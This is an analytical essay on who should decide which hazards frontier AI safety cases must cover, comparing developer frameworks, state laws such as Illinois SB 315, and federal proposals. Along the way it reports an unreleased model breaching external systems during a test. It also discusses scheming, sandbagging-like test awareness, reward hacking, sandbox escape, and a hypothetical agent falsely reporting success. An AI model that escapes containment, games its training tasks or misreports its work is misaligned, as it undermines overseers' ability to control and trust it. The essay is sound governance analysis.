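# Who should decide which hazards an AI safety case must cover

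## What a safety case is and how its list of hazards is set

A safety case is a written argument that a particular use of a system is safe enough, set out step by step with the evidence for each step. The company that builds or runs the system writes the argument, other people look for faults in it, and a board or regulator relies on it when deciding whether the system may go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Operators of railways, offshore platforms and military aircraft now write safety cases too. In 2024 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, began sketching them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading developers, have written safety cases into their policies.

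Safety cases suit a technology that nobody fully understands. A regulator who writes detailed rules has to know which tests and safeguards work, and for frontier AI that knowledge is limited and quickly goes out of date. With a safety case, the regulator states the result it wants, and the developer has to show that the system achieves it. Everyone treats the system as unsafe until the developer's argument is convincing.

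But the regulator still has to explain what "safe" covers. A model may be useless to a would-be bioterrorist but very good at breaking into hospitals' computers. Somebody has to decide which hazards the argument must address, and a hazard left off the list may never be examined.

In the international standard that Feakins and colleagues follow, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A *hazard type* is a broad class of ways in which a system could cause harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. A *mandatory list* is the set of hazard types that a safety case must address before a regulator will accept it for review. The list is *closed* if the developer has to address only the types on it. An *open duty* requires the developer to find and address every hazard that meets a general test,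 such as "could kill many people", whether or not anyone has named it. A *risk threshold* is the level of risk above which a system is unacceptable.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a safety case for a chatbot-style model might contain.

The sketch starts with the top claim that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, which it defines as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This claim has to be about an outcome rather than the developer's diligence, because a developer can run the best available tests and still release something dangerous.

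The developer then sets the scope, the conditions under which the claim holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. Models improve after release as people find better ways to prompt them and connect them to tools, so the scope also includes a margin for a year of such gains. The developer must write a new case once the gains use up that margin.

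In older industries, engineers keep a hazard log, a record of what could go wrong and what they have done about it, from the first design until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have mostly skipped this. The typical AI safety case starts at release, when the developer tests a finished model and reports that it found nothing alarming. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only a small part of the proof. Timing matters for hazard lists too. A developer who knows early that its case must cover biological weapons can remove dangerous material from the training data, which is no longer possible if the hazard is added a month before release.

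The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Buhl and colleagues describe four ways to do this. A developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause serious harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have vouched for it (deference). They expected early cases to rest on inability, and expected that argument to fail as models improved. It is already harder to make for cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws.

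Evidence supports the smallest claims. It can include test scores, expert judgements, trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and reports from outsiders the developer has paid to attack the system.

The last step is review. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a process in which the writer sends the case to a red team, whose job is to break the argument. The red team either sends it back with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back.

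### Four decisions that people run together

The biological weapons example involves four separate judgments. The first is whether every frontier safety case must address these weapons, which is a choice of mandatory hazard type. The second is how large a chance of a deadly attack the public should have to accept, which is the risk threshold. The third is how a particular model could contribute to an attack, perhaps by correcting a novice's laboratory mistakes, and whoever works this out needs to know the model and its users well. The fourth, made by a reviewer, is whether the developer has shown that the risk is below the threshold. The question of who should set hazard lists concerns only the first.

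In practice, people blur the decision about which harms to cover with the decision about how much risk to accept. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI law and counted undefined harms and undefined risk thresholds as a single gap. Parliament could easily fill half of that gap by naming the harms and leaving a regulator to set the thresholds.

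Standard risk management separates these jobs, up to a point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists its usual stages as planning, identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them against the criteria for acceptable risk, and reducing them. Planning covers both those criteria and the scope of the exercise, so the standards put two of the four decisions in the same stage. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that early choices depend on what later stages find. A team studying how a model could help with one kind of attack may discover a hazard that nobody had listed, and a sensible regulator would want to know about it.

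The most important distinction is between the hazard list, which sets the harms to be considered, and the risk threshold, which sets how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects thresholds from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Each figure applies to a particular kind of harm that somebody chose first. Koessler and colleagues state explicitly that a regulator or company has to decide which risk scenarios are in scope before it can ask how much risk is too much. Thresholds can also differ for the same harm. For accidents that kill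 1,000 people, they report acceptable levels from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country.

Their example from rocket launches shows how decisions about the list of hazards and the risk threshold interact. US rules once limited the risk from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. Regulators later replaced these limits with a combined one of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. If a fourth danger were added under separate limits, the total permitted risk would rise to 120 in a million unless the regulator tightened each one. Under the combined limit, the total would stay the same, but it would have to cover four dangers instead of three. So a change to the list can mean that the threshold has to be reconsidered. The reverse doesn't hold, because even a very strict threshold gives no protection against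 a danger it doesn't cover.

Detailed rules about which harms count can also exclude hazards. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold counting only harm within 12 months misses a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. If it counts only direct effects, it leaves out workers who lose their jobs to AI. Whoever writes such rules therefore changes which hazards are covered, even if the headings on the list stay the same.

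### One model, two lists

In an invented case, a developer wants to release a model to the public, and its regulator has a closed list of three hazard types: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. For each type, the developer must show that the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people is below one in ten million.

The developer's safety case has three branches, one for each type of hazard, and the evidence in each is excellent. The top claim is that the risk from each listed type is below the threshold. After months of review, the reviewers find that the argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and the regulator approves the release.

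A neighbouring country uses the same list of hazards but adds large-scale manipulation. The developer submits the same document there, for the same model and safeguards, and the regulator returns it as incomplete. The developer then runs its first proper trial of manipulation and finds that the model can persuade many people to give up their savings over a few weeks of friendly conversation.

Nothing in the original case was wrong. The first review established that the risk from each of three hazard types was below its threshold. Those findings put no limit on the risk from a fourth type, which could be anywhere from negligible to disastrous.

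If the developer's top claim had been that its model was "safe", the first set of reviewers could have objected that three branches weren't enough to support it. The closed list removed that objection by narrowing the claim to fit the evidence. Members of the public who hear that the regulator has approved a safety case will probably still assume that the model is safe. An open duty might have caught the problem, provided that the general test covered financial ruin as well as deaths and that somebody thought to look. The second regulator would also need a way to measure lost savings, since its threshold is set in deaths.

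The example shows that approval under a closed list gives no information about hazards outside it. It doesn't prove that longer lists are better, since each extra hazard type requires more evidence from the developer and more time from reviewers, and the fourth investigation could have found nothing.

Real lists differ in a similar way. The evaluation organisation METR has compared California's frontier AI law with the EU's Code of Practice. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four risks but is not on California's list.

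A published safety case had the same problem. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer never intended. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both great stealth and a good grasp of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case, and published their findings as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that the top claim covered severe harm in general, but the argument supporting it covered only misaligned models. They couldn't tell whether the case was meant to cover a person misusing a scheming model, or plain mistakes.

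Ordinary mistakes can do serious damage. The reviewers cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and a botched software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither involved any stealth, so even a perfect argument about scheming would not address this kind of failure.

### What makes a list legitimate

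A list of hazards can keep a danger from ever being examined, so the developers it binds and the people it leaves exposed both have a stake in who writes it. Legitimacy here means that both groups have good reason to accept the decider's authority. Political scientists divide it into input, throughput and output legitimacy, and each has a rough test.

- Who authorised the decision: can the people who live with the list trace the decider's power back to someone they can vote out or overrule?
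- How fairly it was made: did those affected get a hearing, and reasons, from someone who stood to gain nothing from the answer?
- How well it protects people: does the list include the hazards that go on to hurt them?

A decision-maker can pass one test and fail another. An elected parliament that hears only from industry lobbyists has authority, but its process isn't fair. A company's safety team may do best on protection because it may spot a hazard years before any legislator hears of it, but voters never gave it the authority to decide. Protection is also the hardest test to judge when the decision is made, since the hazards that matter may not appear until later.

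Google DeepMind wrote, in a passage the outside reviewers quote, that society should decide whether a harm counts as severe. The reviewers replied that society hasn't decided, and that a developer must at least state what scale of harm its safety case covers. They supplied their own definition of severe harm: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. This was a reasonable way to proceed with the review, but it meant that six people with no public mandate decided what "severe" would mean.

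Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, and the Commons committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. Both are discussing how much risk to accept, but their reasoning seems to apply to hazard lists too, because the public bears the consequences in either case. Expertise matters more for a hazard list, though, because a citizen can judge how many deaths are too many without being an expert but can't list a hazard without knowing that it exists.

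### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU, the UK and the three US states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois) all let developers release a frontier model without first getting a safety case approved. The Commons committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and listed the absence of safety evidence before release as one of ten gaps. Australia announced plans in November 2026 for six safety and security duties on frontier AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), but it has set no date for the legislation.

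These places have partial substitutes instead. The most common is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and how it responds to them. Reports on individual models come closer to a safety case. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. Signatories to the EU's Code are expected to produce a report on each model. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

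None of this amounts to a safety case. A framework applies to a whole company, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues point out that a safety case would have to justify the framework by showing that a developer who follows it keeps the risk acceptable. A summary of test results contains no such argument. Safety cases are also technically difficult to write. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet produce a full and correct one for a frontier system, and they listed how to word the top claim among the open problems.

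The substitutes already depend on hazard lists, though. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, the law covers mass harm that a model causes by enabling weapons, committing serious crimes or escaping its developer's control. Each company chose the list in its own framework. These frameworks have in turn shaped the laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the US proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry was already doing.

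## The case for letting developers name the hazards

Frontier developers already choose which hazards their safety frameworks cover, and there is a serious case for letting them do the same in safety cases, beginning with how much they know about their models. A developer has the training data, the failed experiments and the logs of what its model did in testing, while a regulator usually sees only the finished product. Some hazards are hard for outsiders to think of. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes sabotage by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer never intended. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge its safety. An official would have trouble naming that hazard without knowing how much a developer uses its models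 for its own work.

The same machine can also pose different hazards in different places. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it may hurt a frail person who moves unexpectedly, so engineers limit the force it can use. In a factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Anyone writing a single hazard list for humanoid robots would struggle to make it useful in both places.

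### How engineers find hazards

Engineers have methods for finding hazards that nobody has listed. One of the best known is HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, which comes from the chemical industry. A small team of people who designed the system and people who work with it goes through the design piece by piece, asking how each piece could depart from its purpose. For a hospital syringe pump, which pushes a drug into a patient at a set rate, the study would go roughly like this:

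1. The team writes down what the pump should do, such as deliver five millilitres of painkiller an hour.
2. It applies a standard set of guide words to that purpose, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". "More" gives a pump that delivers the drug too fast.
3. It looks for causes and consequences. A nurse might type 50 instead of 5, or a valve might stick, and the patient could stop breathing.
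4. It checks whether the existing safeguards, such as an upper limit on the rate, are good enough.
5. It records the result, gives somebody the job of fixing any weakness, and moves on to the next guide word.

This process produces the list of hazards at the end. It is hard to give developers a complete list at the start, because the hazards depend on details of design and use that the list's author hasn't seen.

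The method carries over fairly well to an AI system with a definite job. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to fix faults in its appointment software. "No" might mean that the agent fails to fix a fault but reports success. "More" might mean that it fixes the fault but also deletes some records that looked like duplicates. Either failure could cause a patient to miss chemotherapy, though neither would matter much in a student's practice project.

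A general-purpose model is much harder to analyse, because it has no single purpose to depart from. McDermid and colleagues describe how difficult it is to analyse even an electric car motor separately from the car. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, and the engineers have to work through every arrangement. A chatbot has far more uses than a motor, and its developer doesn't know most of them. Deliberate misuse adds a further difficulty, because a model that gives a terrorist accurate chemistry advice may be working as designed. Long (2026) notes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers usually concentrate on harm from a system's intended use rather than from abuse.

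Frontier developers list broad dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks. McDermid and colleagues point out that these aren't hazards in the engineers' sense, since nobody can tell whether a capability such as autonomy is harmful or useful without knowing what the system is for. They also knew of no safety science behind the frameworks. And the developers wrote their lists in advance. So HAZOP strongly supports letting developers work out how a particular system could cause harm, but it gives much weaker support for letting them choose the hazard types, because the types in their frameworks don't come from that kind of analysis.

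A defender of this view can argue that developers should name the hazards. They could study particular uses of their models, group the hazards they find into types, and show reviewers how they did it. Outsiders could then challenge the list. Older industries do something similar. McDermid and colleagues explain that developers there carry out most of the analysis because it requires access to the design, while independent reviewers check it, with more independence where the potential harm is greater. They think this has worked well in aerospace and healthcare, even through large changes in technology such as the move to composite materials in aircraft.

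### Box-ticking and blame

A regulator's list can also discourage a developer from looking for other hazards. If the official form has five headings, staff have good reason to cover those five well but little reason to look for a sixth hazard.

Anthropic has had a similar problem with rules it wrote for itself. Its first policy, in September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance and called for a full assessment every three months. Thirteen months later, Anthropic dropped the prespecified tests because they might miss emerging risks. It also doubled the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their methods. These rules covered tests rather than hazard types, so they are only indirect evidence about hazard lists. But Anthropic changed them after about a year even though the people who wrote them knew the models better than any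 regulator would.

If developers have to find the hazards themselves, as British law requires of offshore oil and gas operators, they are also responsible for any they leave out. When a government writes the list, a developer whose model causes an unlisted kind of harm can fairly reply that it did everything the government asked.

Both arguments work best against a closed list of hazards. A regulator could name a few hazard types and require developers to look for others, and developers would still be responsible for any they missed. Anyone who wants developers to have sole control needs to show that even a short compulsory list does harm, perhaps by taking up the time of the few people who can spot new hazards.

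### What developers have chosen

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments let companies choose which hazards to cover. Sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below those thresholds. The commitments did not specify which severe risks to cover and were not legally binding. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies.

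The table compares five of them. Anthropic's version was still current in early December 2026. The other four date from 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI still described its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation of its approach. Meta owns Facebook, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

| Developer | Version | Hazard types |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
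| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks |
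| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks; loss of control |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only hazard on all five lists. Four companies list cyberattacks, but Anthropic has no separate threshold for them. Only Google DeepMind lists manipulation.

A company may still address a hazard that its framework leaves out. Anthropic explains that its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, and that its usage rules and its research on social effects deal with other concerns. Every three to six months, it must also publish a report on the risks of its models. It must cover at least the listed threats, can add others, and must state the criteria it used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. Outsiders who think a hazard is missing can then check whether the criteria were bad or Anthropic applied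 them badly.

### Additions and removals

The best-known removal is OpenAI's. Its first framework, from 2023, had four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had said at the time that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In principle, a model could therefore have been unfit for release because it was too persuasive.

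In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked hazards. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also adopted a general test for which hazards to track. According to The Decoder, a hazard must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

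Persuasion could easily fail that test, because manipulation tends to work slowly, people can sometimes change their minds back, and its effects are hard to measure. But the test is a questionable way to choose hazards. A company needs something it can measure if it wants a threshold to trigger new safeguards, but being hard to measure doesn't make a danger less severe, and a slow one can still ruin a great many people. OpenAI put several hard-to-measure dangers, including autonomous replication and the bypassing of safety mechanisms, into a second group for further research. This is better than dropping them, but a safety case built only on the tracked categories wouldn't have to address them.

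Fortune found that some outside experts praised the clearer categories and the attention to emerging threats, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were worried. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks and that its own list of the changes was incomplete. The second complaint matters for the developers' case because, if companies are to have the power to remove a hazard, other people at least need to be able to see that they have done it.

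Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework. It defined this as the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm. The company said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. The original 2024 framework listed autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. A February 2025 revision removed autonomy as a separate domain and added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

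Two leading companies considered much the same danger in the same year and came to opposite decisions. Both gave respectable reasons. Members of the public who might be manipulated had no say in either decision, and got different protection depending on which chatbot they used.

Anthropic's changes have been more gradual. In October 2024 it stopped treating the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards, because it concluded that the levels it first had in mind didn't require them. In the same revision it added AI research, because a model that speeds up AI development could bring advances faster than the company could evaluate them. It has since rewritten that threshold several times, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In March 2025 Anthropic still used the usual heading of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but its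 current policy names only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains the February rewrite at length but doesn't mention this change.

These histories support the developers on one point, that companies can revise their hazard lists within months. Sometimes they add hazards, but they can remove them just as quickly, and each company decides how much to explain.

### OpenAI's list for training runs

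The most recent example concerns training rather than release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during an internal test of its hacking abilities. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and began rewriting its safety rules. It also wrote, in a passage thezvi quotes, that it needed an approach "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

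OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* six weeks later. The company now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The hazards are ones that arise while a model is still learning. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes three areas that the documentation has to cover:

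- **Alignment.** Training might teach the model bad habits. It may learn to get high scores by exploiting flaws in its tasks, or to behave differently when it recognises a test. Staff and AI agents look for faulty tasks and repair them.
- **Containment.** The model might get out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which it trains. OpenAI wants several layers of security around the sandbox, repeated attempts to break them, and records that nobody can alter.
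- **Monitoring.** Staff might fail to notice that something has gone wrong. The monitors should catch known types of misaligned behaviour, and training should stop automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

OpenAI chose these areas itself. Under the guidelines, another member of the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the people running the training must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. An internal oversight body can read the documents. OpenAI has invited outside comments and wants to publish its findings after serious incidents, but no outsider has to agree to the list of hazards.

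This case is a strong example for supporters of developer choice. The company saw the problem first, understood the technical details, and issued new guidelines before most legislatures could have held a hearing. It also makes sense for the list of hazards to concentrate on what the model might do by itself, because a model in training has no public users.

But the guidelines came after the incident. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had put the bypassing of safety mechanisms in its research group of hazards, and a model that reaches systems outside its test environment seems to belong there at least as much as under ordinary cyberattacks. The monitors are also meant to catch *known* types of misalignment. The dissenting report is the obvious place to raise an unknown type, but how often that happens will depend on whether colleagues feel free to tell the chief scientist that the argument has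 left something out.

### Comparing one developer with another

Critics of developer choice object that different lists make companies hard to compare. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each report that a new model is acceptably safe in every category on its own list, OpenAI has covered three hazard types and Google DeepMind five. Neither a customer nor a regulator can tell from this which model is safer, and a company could improve its results by deleting its worst category.

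Supporters of developer choice reply that differences between lists are useful because nobody yet knows what the right list is. If every company had to use the same list, they would all miss the same hazards. With several lists, one company can notice a hazard and others can add it to theirs. The hazard of automated AI research may have spread this way. Google DeepMind included it in its first framework in 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for it that October, and OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category in April 2025. Anthropic also credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months.

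Manipulation is a less convincing example than it looks. Google DeepMind says it added manipulation because of its own research, but the EU had published its Code of Practice, which also covers manipulation, only two months earlier. It's hard to know how much the company's list was influenced by the Code. The other companies in the table had not added manipulation in the versions shown there. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help the industry and governments agree about risks, but has since conceded that this mostly didn't happen, partly because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

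Variety in companies' hazard lists helps only when a company adds a hazard that its rivals have missed, because everybody may then learn something. If a company leaves out a hazard that its rivals have already found, nobody learns anything and its users have less protection. Variety is therefore a good reason to let developers add hazards to a common list, but not much of a reason to let them omit hazards from it.

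Developers are starting to work with two lists of hazards, their own and the one set by law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. In that document, "systemic" risks are those that either law covers. OpenAI took harmful manipulation off its own list in 2025, but the European Code names it, so OpenAI should now be dealing with it again. Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations in separate documents, so that its own policy can stay focused on the risks it considers most important.

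## The case for legislatures and public regulators

OpenAI and Google DeepMind could make opposite decisions about manipulation because no American law specified whether it counted as a hazard. Supporters of public control think legislators or regulators should make such decisions, because the results also affect people who are not a company's customers.

Suppose a hazard list leaves out biological weapons, and somebody uses a model to start an epidemic. Most of those who fall ill will never have used the model or accepted its terms of service, and choosing another chatbot wouldn't have protected them. Whoever wrote the list decided, in effect, to expose them to a risk nobody had examined. On this view, only politicians the public can vote out, or officials who answer to those politicians, have the authority to make that decision.

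The argument would apply even if every developer were careful and honest, because being careful doesn't give a company authority over strangers. Many of its supporters also distrust the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, argues that developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and too often put profit ahead of public safety.

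Naming hazards is partly technical work, as developers can point out, but it also requires value judgments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both employ excellent researchers, yet they disagreed about whether manipulation belonged on the list. Part of their disagreement was about values, such as how much weight to give slow harms. An engineer can measure how persuasive a model is, but has no special insight into whether a slow harm matters enough to delay a release.

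Elections give voters only loose control over hazard lists, though. Few people will choose a candidate because of a hazard list, and legislators answer only to their own voters, while people use the same models nearly everywhere. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. British voters can't change a list written in Sacramento by electing different MPs. Public control gives some of the people at risk more say than a company's safety team does, but it leaves out many others.

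Supporters also differ over how much of the hazard list the legislature should write. It can name the hazards in the statute or use the statute to require an expert agency to list them.

### A list in the statute

California, New York and Illinois have all put their hazards in the statute, in very similar words. Illinois's is the newest law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, defines a "catastrophic risk" in the version that the state senate passed. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

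- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or that, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended by S.8828. California's law has the same three branches. The wording has also reached Congress, where the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, opens its definition of catastrophic risk with almost the same sentence, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

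The quality of this one definition therefore matters, and its details exclude more than its headings suggest. In an invented case, a criminal uses a model that is very good at breaking into hospitals' computers to attack a chain of hospitals. The criminal reads each suggestion and approves every step, and 60 patients die. The death toll is high enough, but none of the three branches seems to apply. The model didn't help with a weapon of the listed kinds, it didn't act without human oversight, and it never escaped anyone's control. If the criminal had left the model to carry out the attack unsupervised, the second branch would probably cover the same 60 deaths.

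Manipulation is another awkward case. The second branch includes theft by false pretence, which might cover an unsupervised model that lies to people to get their savings. But the losses would have to exceed $1 billion and come from a single incident, and thousands of separate conversations over several weeks might not count as one.

The Illinois text also has three exclusions. Information doesn't count if people can find it in much the same form outside an AI model. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count unless the model materially contributed to it. The definition also leaves out any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not assess what could go wrong when a federal agency lawfully uses its model. This last exclusion is a political choice that no engineer would arrive at by studying a design piece by piece. But it is visible, so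 anybody can read it, look up who voted for it and campaign to have it removed.

A company can revise its framework and leave outsiders to work out which hazards it dropped. Removing a hazard from SB 315 would require introducing a bill and winning a vote, which is the main advantage of listing hazards in the statute. The same procedure also makes it slow to add hazards.

However, a list written by elected legislators isn't necessarily independent of the industry. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones closest to what the industry was already doing. The legislators didn't simply copy any one company. They included radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI's framework doesn't track, and left out AI self-improvement, which it does. But there is little evidence that legislatures will name hazards that the companies would rather ignore. The state laws do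 well on the test of who authorised the decision, but less well on fairness if bills that asked for more than the industry was already doing had little chance of passing.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, but the auditors will mostly check whether each developer has followed its own framework. A statutory list of hazards would have much more force if the auditors checked each company against it.

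From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework has to explain which thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and what it does about the results.

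So the legislature defined the hazards but left each developer to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. A hypothetical company could have a framework with an elaborate procedure for biological weapons, which its staff follow exactly, but only one sentence on loss of control. That sentence commits the company to an assessment whenever senior managers think one is necessary, but the managers never decide that one is.

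The auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedure for biological weapons. The sentence on loss of control is harder to assess. The auditor could object, on a fair reading of the Act, that the company hasn't really described how it assesses a risk that the law names. But the Act doesn't require a separate threshold for each of the three causes or set a standard for how good a threshold has to be, so the company could reply that it wrote down its approach and followed it. If the missing hazard were large-scale manipulation instead, the auditor would usually have no grounds to object.

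The statutory definition therefore gives auditors some help when a developer ignores a listed hazard, but very little when the developer covers one badly. The penalties for breaking the law are also small. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

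The federal FRONTIER Act would give reviewers a bigger job. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), also from Trahan's office, explains that the largest developers would have to hire verifiers, licensed by a federal official, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A verifier could therefore fail a company that had followed a bad framework perfectly. This is much closer to reviewing a safety case, but somebody would also have to decide what level is acceptable, and a verifier paid by the developer is an odd choice to make that decision.

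### A list from an agency

The other option is that the legislature sets the aim and an agency's specialists write the list of hazards. Voters then have indirect control, because they elect the legislators who create and fund the agency and can change its instructions. In the United States, the courts also limit how much of such a decision Congress can delegate.

The clearest American proposal comes from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), published in October, she proposes that NIST, the federal government's standards institute, write measurable safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would have to address:

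- cyberattacks that use AI;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of human control;
- automated improvement, and autonomous agents that escape from secure test environments.

Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards. The auditors would compare the model with rules that a public body had written, which is the most important difference from Illinois. Cantwell's wording also covers more cyberattacks because it has no condition about human oversight. It would include the attack on the hospitals, in which the criminal approved every step.

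Cantwell's outline would have Congress and NIST share control over the list. She introduces the four items with the word "including", which suggests that they are a minimum and that NIST could add more. She also wants regular updates. If a law kept that structure, Congress would guarantee that certain hazards stayed on the list, and NIST could add others without waiting for a vote. But the outline isn't a bill, and much would depend on how drafters turned the word "including" in a press release into a legal power.

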